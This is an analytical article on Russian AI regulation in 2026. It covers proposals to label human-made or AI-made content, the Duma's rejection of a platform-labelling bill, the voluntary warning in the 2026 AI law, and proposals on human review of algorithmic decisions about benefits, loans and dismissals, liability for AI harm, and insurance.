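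Defining AI-made content would also be a problem. Andrey Svintsov, then a deputy chairman of Gorelkin's committee, told TASS in August that labelling AI content was pointless, Говорит Москва reported. He said that even an ordinary photo filter is a primitive AI model, so everything would end up with a label. By the same reasoning, almost no photograph taken on a modern phone would qualify for a "human-made" label. Svintsov nevertheless said that work on labelling human material was under way.

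In his known remarks, Gorelkin doesn't explain who would check the label, who would pay or what would happen to someone who used it falsely. www1.ru, reporting his interview, asks how anyone could verify that content was made without AI. Gorelkin judged mandatory AI labels by whether they could work in practice. His own proposal does badly by that standard, except perhaps for press photography, where an editor can ask for the original file.

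Kim compared labelling human-made work to labelling vegetables as free of pesticides, and expected some kind of "green content". Mikhail Shvydkoi, the president's special representative for international cultural cooperation, argued for labelling AI-made work instead. In October he said that art made with AI should carry a label like the one on genetically modified products, РИА Новости reported. Labelling human-made work suits a market where most content is artificial, while a warning on AI-made work suits one where buyers still assume that a person made it.

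### The Duma's vote and the voluntary label

The Duma rejected the bill on 10 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information*. By then Gorelkin's argument had become more technical. According to Sostav, he said the measure was hard to implement and did not define when the label should be added or who would be responsible for its accuracy. This was a better criticism than the one about 90% of the internet. A video passes from the AI service to an editor, then to the person who uploads it and finally to the platform. The bill put the whole duty on the platform, which has the least information about how the video was made.

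According to rb.ru, the government dropped mandatory labelling after criticism when it rewrote the March draft in June. Gorelkin had asked for this in March, but businesses and lawyers had also criticised the draft, and there is no evidence that his objection decided the matter. His proposed label for human work did not get into the law.

Under the 2026 AI law, users who make audio or visual material with a large foundation model can choose to attach a warning that AI was involved, and they agree on its format with the model's provider, РИА Новости reported on 8 July. From 1 March 2027, sites and apps that distribute information in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and have more than 500,000 users a day, must make it technically possible to place the warning on personal pages. The platforms don't have to look for AI content themselves, the media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya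 told Известия.

Users could already write "made with AI" under a video, so the law mainly adds a button for labelling it. The format depends on private agreements, so the same warning may look different between services. Experts told Business FM that the clause could encourage self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud. The clause avoids nearly all the costs Gorelkin complained about but does not address his point about scammers.

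Gorelkin questioned whether platforms could carry out the duty at a sensible cost and whether the rule would last, both for a clause in a broad draft and for a separate bill on a single use of AI. The episode therefore does not show that he opposes general AI laws or supports sectoral ones. He proposed a label himself, so he did not object to labels in principle.

### Proposals since August

Within weeks of the law's signing, two groups tried to make labels compulsory again. The technology site CNews reports that a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, which had criticised the March draft, prepared amendments that would require users to label images, audio and video. On 17 August four deputies, Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev, introduced a bill that puts the duty on whoever provides access to a large foundation model. Парламентская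 газета reports that the deputies want to protect citizens from disinformation and reduce crimes that use AI-made material. РИА Новости attributes the bill to the Communist faction.

| Measure | Who labels | Material | Who sets the format | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected bill | Platforms | Realistic AI video | The bill itself | Rejected on 10 June 2026 |
| 2026 AI law | Users, if they wish | Audio and visual material from large foundation models | The user and the provider of the model | Platform duty starts on 1 March 2027 |
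| Working-group amendments | Users, by obligation | Images, audio and video | The state | Draft, with no known introduction in the Duma |
| Communist bill | Providers of large foundation models | Material that these models create or change | The government | Introduced on 17 August 2026, with no known vote |

The working group chose the labelling design most open to Gorelkin's criticism. It relies on the honesty of the person posting and has no penalty yet for leaving out the label. Experts cited by CNews doubted that it would work against deepfakes.

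The Communist bill is harder to dismiss because it spares platforms the cost of detection and doesn't depend on a fraudster's consent. It is weak on foreign services that ignore Russian law, models below the size threshold, and open models that people run themselves, without a provider. To cover these open models, a government would have to regulate model downloads, which would be a much larger step than requiring a label.

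Gorelkin has made no known comment on either proposal. His cost argument would not apply to the Communist bill as it stands, so his view of the bill would show whether he objects to burdens on platforms or to all compulsory AI labels.

Deputies keep suggesting narrower labels. In November Sangadzhi Tarbaev, a member of the Duma's culture committee, proposed labelling classic works that a neural network has continued, according to REGIONS.ru. A publisher normally knows whether it commissioned an AI-written ending to an unfinished Gogol novel, so this label would need no detection software. It would also cover text, which the 2026 AI law's warning does not.

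## Decisions made by AI and liability for harm

On 19 October 2026 Gorelkin proposed protections for people assessed by algorithms. RT на русском, citing the online newspaper Газета.Ru, reports that he wants organisations to warn people in advance that an algorithm will be involved in the assessment. Anyone unhappy with the result could ask for a human to review the case, which he said "should become a mandatory part of using such systems". The organisation would have 30 days to deal with the request.

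He called these guarantees especially important for dismissals, loan applications and benefits. He would also ban people from merely agreeing with a program's conclusion, and require the responsible specialist to write a short justification of the decision. It is unclear whether he wants a justification for every decision or only for contested ones. No bill or later statement from him on the subject has turned up.

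### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a mother of two applies for the monthly benefit that Russia's Social Fund pays to low-income families with children. A program checks her application against tax, property and vehicle registers. Owning more than one car normally rules a family out, and the register still lists a second car that she sold in the spring. The program recommends a refusal, and a clerk presses "confirm". This case is invented but realistic. Bredikhin (2026), in *Цифровое администрирование и права человека*, lists automated refusals of payments among the features of Russian administration today.

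Under Gorelkin's proposal, the application form would tell her that an algorithm will assess her claim. The clerk could no longer just confirm the refusal. If he had to explain it in his own words, he might look at the file and find the sale contract. If he refused her anyway, she could ask for a review and get an answer within 30 days. In his reported remarks, Gorelkin doesn't say that someone other than the clerk must do the review, which would be an obvious requirement to add.

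Current law already contains part of this. Article 16 of the personal data law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that relies on consent or a federal law to make such a decision must explain how it is made and its possible consequences. It must also answer any objection within 30 days, the same deadline as Gorelkin's, but Article 16 does not require a human to consider the objection.

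The bigger gap in Article 16 is the word "solely". Because a clerk pressed the button, the Social Fund can argue that a human made the decision and the article doesn't apply. Oleg Kipkaev, who heads the department for supervising IT law at the Prosecutor General's Office, discussed this situation at a round table on 29 September. According to Парламентская газета, he said lawyers need to know whether the employee checked the output, studied the original data and could have disagreed. In his view, it is no longer enough to divide systems into those where the machine decides and those where a human decides.

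The European Union has dealt with the same problem, and Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions*, describes it as a pioneer in this field. Its data protection regulation has given people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions since 2018. In December 2023, its Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank in the EU cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the loan refusal.

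Gorelkin's proposal would change less for the mother than for someone refused a loan, because she already has other remedies in Russia. The Social Fund has to give reasons for a refusal, and she can go to court. She can also complain under the law on state services, which normally requires a reasoned answer within 15 working days. If Gorelkin's 30 days replaced that deadline, she would wait longer.

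| Decision | What the person can use now | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Reasons for the refusal, an official complaint and a court claim | A warning about the algorithm, and a ban on confirming its conclusion without independent reasoning |
| Loan | A credit history file, and an objection under Article 16 if no human took part | A warning, a human review, and written reasons from a lender that may now refuse without giving any |
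| Dismissal | A court claim for reinstatement and back pay | A warning, and a review that could settle the dispute without a court |

Article 86 of the Labour Code already forbids employers to base decisions affecting a worker's interests on personal data obtained solely through automated processing, and it has no exception for consent. But a worker who doesn't know that a program rated him can hardly invoke it. Krylov (2023), in *Искусственный интеллект и проблема прозрачности автоматизированного принятия решений в сфере труда*, argues that employees have a legitimate interest in the transparency of such decisions, and Gorelkin's warning would give them some of that transparency.

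### Who pays when AI causes harm

The 2026 AI law has only a general clause on liability. Российская газета wrote in July that who answers for what AI does would be worked out later. Russia has no detailed special rules on harm caused with AI, but the ordinary liability rules still apply, although *Этико-правовые рамки для искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a commentary by the news agency НИА-Федерация, claims that legislation doesn't settle liability for such harm at all.

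Under the Civil Code, whoever causes harm must compensate for it in full unless they prove they were not at fault. An organisation pays for harm that its employees cause at work, and the treasury pays for unlawful acts by officials. Owners of especially dangerous things, such as vehicles, usually pay even without fault. A pedestrian hit by a driverless lorry therefore has a fairly simple claim, while someone refused a loan has a weak one, because a bank has no duty to lend and the applicant would struggle to prove a loss.

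An AI system cannot be sued or punished. Deputy justice minister Fedorov told РИА Новости in June that AI cannot be the subject of a crime because it has no consciousness or will. Someone else must therefore be liable, and a hypothetical dismissal shows how that liability is divided.

A warehouse company buys a model that counts workers' absences from camera footage. The model records a loader as absent when he is behind tall shelves, a personnel manager signs his dismissal, and a court reinstates him four months later. He earned 80,000 roubles a month, so the company owes him 320,000 roubles in back pay, plus compensation for distress. The company can try to recover money from the manager, but the Labour Code normally caps an employee's liability at one month's average pay. If she earns 100,000 roubles a month, the company must bear at least 220,000 roubles itself.

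The company can then claim against the developer, but it would have to show that the model was defective and that the cameras had been installed properly, and the licence may cap the developer's liability. The loader has little reason to sue the developer, because his employer must compensate him whatever went wrong inside the model. Present law protects him reasonably well, but it does much less to make the developer careful, since the developer bears the loss only if its contract with the company allows it.

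In a related dispute, reported by www1.ru in July 2025, Moscow's Preobrazhensky court ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a manager named Rozhnova after transferring her duties to AI. The court reinstated her and ordered the company to pay for her enforced absence, delayed wages and moral damage. The case concerned AI taking over an employee's work rather than making a decision about her, but the court held the employer liable, as the general rules would suggest.

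Kipkaev wants the law to separate the liability of the developer, the organisation that introduced the system and the person who used its output. According to Парламентская газета, he said that nobody should be held formally liable for a decision they had no real power to change. That would help the personnel manager if her boss expected her to sign whatever the model produced. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, makes such a division. It sets out when the developer, the operator or a third party who interfered with the algorithm is liable to the user, the lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk told Известия.

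Talia Khabrieva, the director of the government's institute of legislation, has proposed a simpler solution for public bodies, consisting of three rules, Российская газета reports: decisions that need discretion stay with officials, the agency responsible for a decision is presumed liable for it, and a citizen may demand that a human consider the case. Under the second rule, the mother in the benefit case would not have to find out whether the clerk, the program or the vehicle register was to blame. The third rule resembles Gorelkin's proposal.

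### Liability insurance

Russia requires insurance for AI harm only in experimental legal regimes. Participants must insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from AI. Each regime's programme sets the minimum insured sum and the risks covered. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, the insurer can pay even if the company running the test is small.

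Insurance makes it more likely that money will be available for compensation, but it doesn't determine who was at fault, and a bank that uses a scoring model outside such a regime doesn't have to buy it. Experts at a conference in Kazan on 31 October proposed compulsory insurance for all owners of AI systems, according to ГАРАНТ.РУ. Such insurance would be easier to arrange for robots, whose collisions insurers can count and price, than for decisions about people.

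### Two proposals that go further

RT на русском reports in the same article that the Duma is considering whether to draft a separate law on AI and civil law. The law would divide liability for errors among the employee, the organisation and the model's creator. RT doesn't attribute the idea to Gorelkin or name a sponsor.

Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma committee on state-building and legislation, is a more likely source of liability rules than Gorelkin. He also co-chairs the presidential council on civil legislation, which set up its working group on AI in July. According to Российская газета, the group's first concern is copyright, but Krasheninnikov also spoke more generally of bringing the Civil Code into line with the 2026 AI law. If liability rules go into the Code, his committee would probably lead on the bill, and Gorelkin's would at most comment on it.

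The other proposal is October's expert draft law on the safe use of AI systems. Sergei Karpovich of the IT company T1 told Российская газета that the draft would create a register of trusted systems, let users refuse, in certain cases, to deal with a neural network, and require a human to review significant decisions. *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026), published in May, describes a draft with the same title by a working group of the Federation Council, so the October text is probably a later version.

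The draft overlaps with Gorelkin's proposal on human review, but its right of refusal is stronger. Under the draft, a loan applicant could refuse assessment by a model at the start, and the bank would have to assess her by hand even if the model would have approved her. Under Gorelkin's proposal, the model assesses her first, and she asks for a human only if she dislikes the result. This is cheaper for the bank, but the reviewer sees the model's decision before forming a view.

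Gorelkin is not known to have backed either proposal, or to have said whom he would hold liable when AI causes harm.

### What human review would cost and what it would catch

Banks and agencies will object to the expense, which depends on whether employees must review automated decisions only on request or justify every one. Gorelkin's reported remarks leave this open. A large bank that refuses 700,000 applications a month would need about 15 full-time employees if 1% of those applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes. It would need about 365 if an employee had to spend five minutes justifying every refusal. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that review on request is affordable and that requiring a written justification for each automated decision would remove much of the reason for automating.

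The cost is also uneven, since a small lender has to train reviewers even if it gets few requests. The entrepreneur Denis Astafyev, who founded a financial technology platform, told Российская газета that requirements should depend on risk, since repeated checks make sense in medicine but only add expense for a greeting card generator. Gorelkin's three examples fit this approach, because a wrong decision about a job, a loan or a benefit can leave someone without an income or a home.

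A more serious objection is that reviewers approve by habit. There is some evidence of this from Michigan, which used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed the cases and found that about 85% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had played some part. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but it suggests that errors can remain very common even when human involvement reduces them.

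Gorelkin anticipated this objection, so he wants a justification in the specialist's own words. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because a hurried clerk can paste the same paragraph into every file or ask a chatbot to write it. Kipkaev suggests a safeguard in Парламентская газета that is harder to fake. He wants an organisation to be able to reconstruct which system it used, what data went in, what came out and what the human did next, without having to disclose the program's code. An inspector could then see, for example, that a clerk had opened a file for only four seconds. Agencies could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

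The last obstacle is political. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said in September that no second package of AI measures is under discussion. Gorelkin doesn't need a package, because parliament could extend Article 16 with a few paragraphs and any deputy can introduce such a bill. But if the bill made the Social Fund hire reviewers with federal money, the Constitution would require the government's opinion before it could go forward. A bill limited to lenders and private employers would avoid that step, because they pay their own staff.

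### Is this a sectoral rule or a general one?

One way to create a right to human review in employment, credit and welfare is for parliament to write it separately into the Labour Code, the consumer credit law and the law on social benefits. Under this sectoral approach, the labour inspectorate would enforce one part and the central bank another. Deadlines could differ, and the mother could keep her 15 working days. But if an algorithm turned someone down for a flat or a university place, that person would have no right to human review until parliament amended another law.

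Parliament could also put the right into the personal data law as a single rule covering every decision that seriously affects a person. The rule would be general, but it would not be a framework law, because it would create one specific right and leave little to later decrees. Roskomnadzor, the agency that supervises personal data, would enforce it across all sectors, including some it knows little about.

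The second route seems closer to Gorelkin's words, because he called the guarantees "especially important" in his three areas, which implies that they should apply elsewhere too. It also avoids an argument over what counts as AI. The program that refused the mother only compared registers and applied a fixed rule about cars. Many people would not call that AI, so a right limited to AI might not cover her. Article 16 applies to automated processing of any kind.
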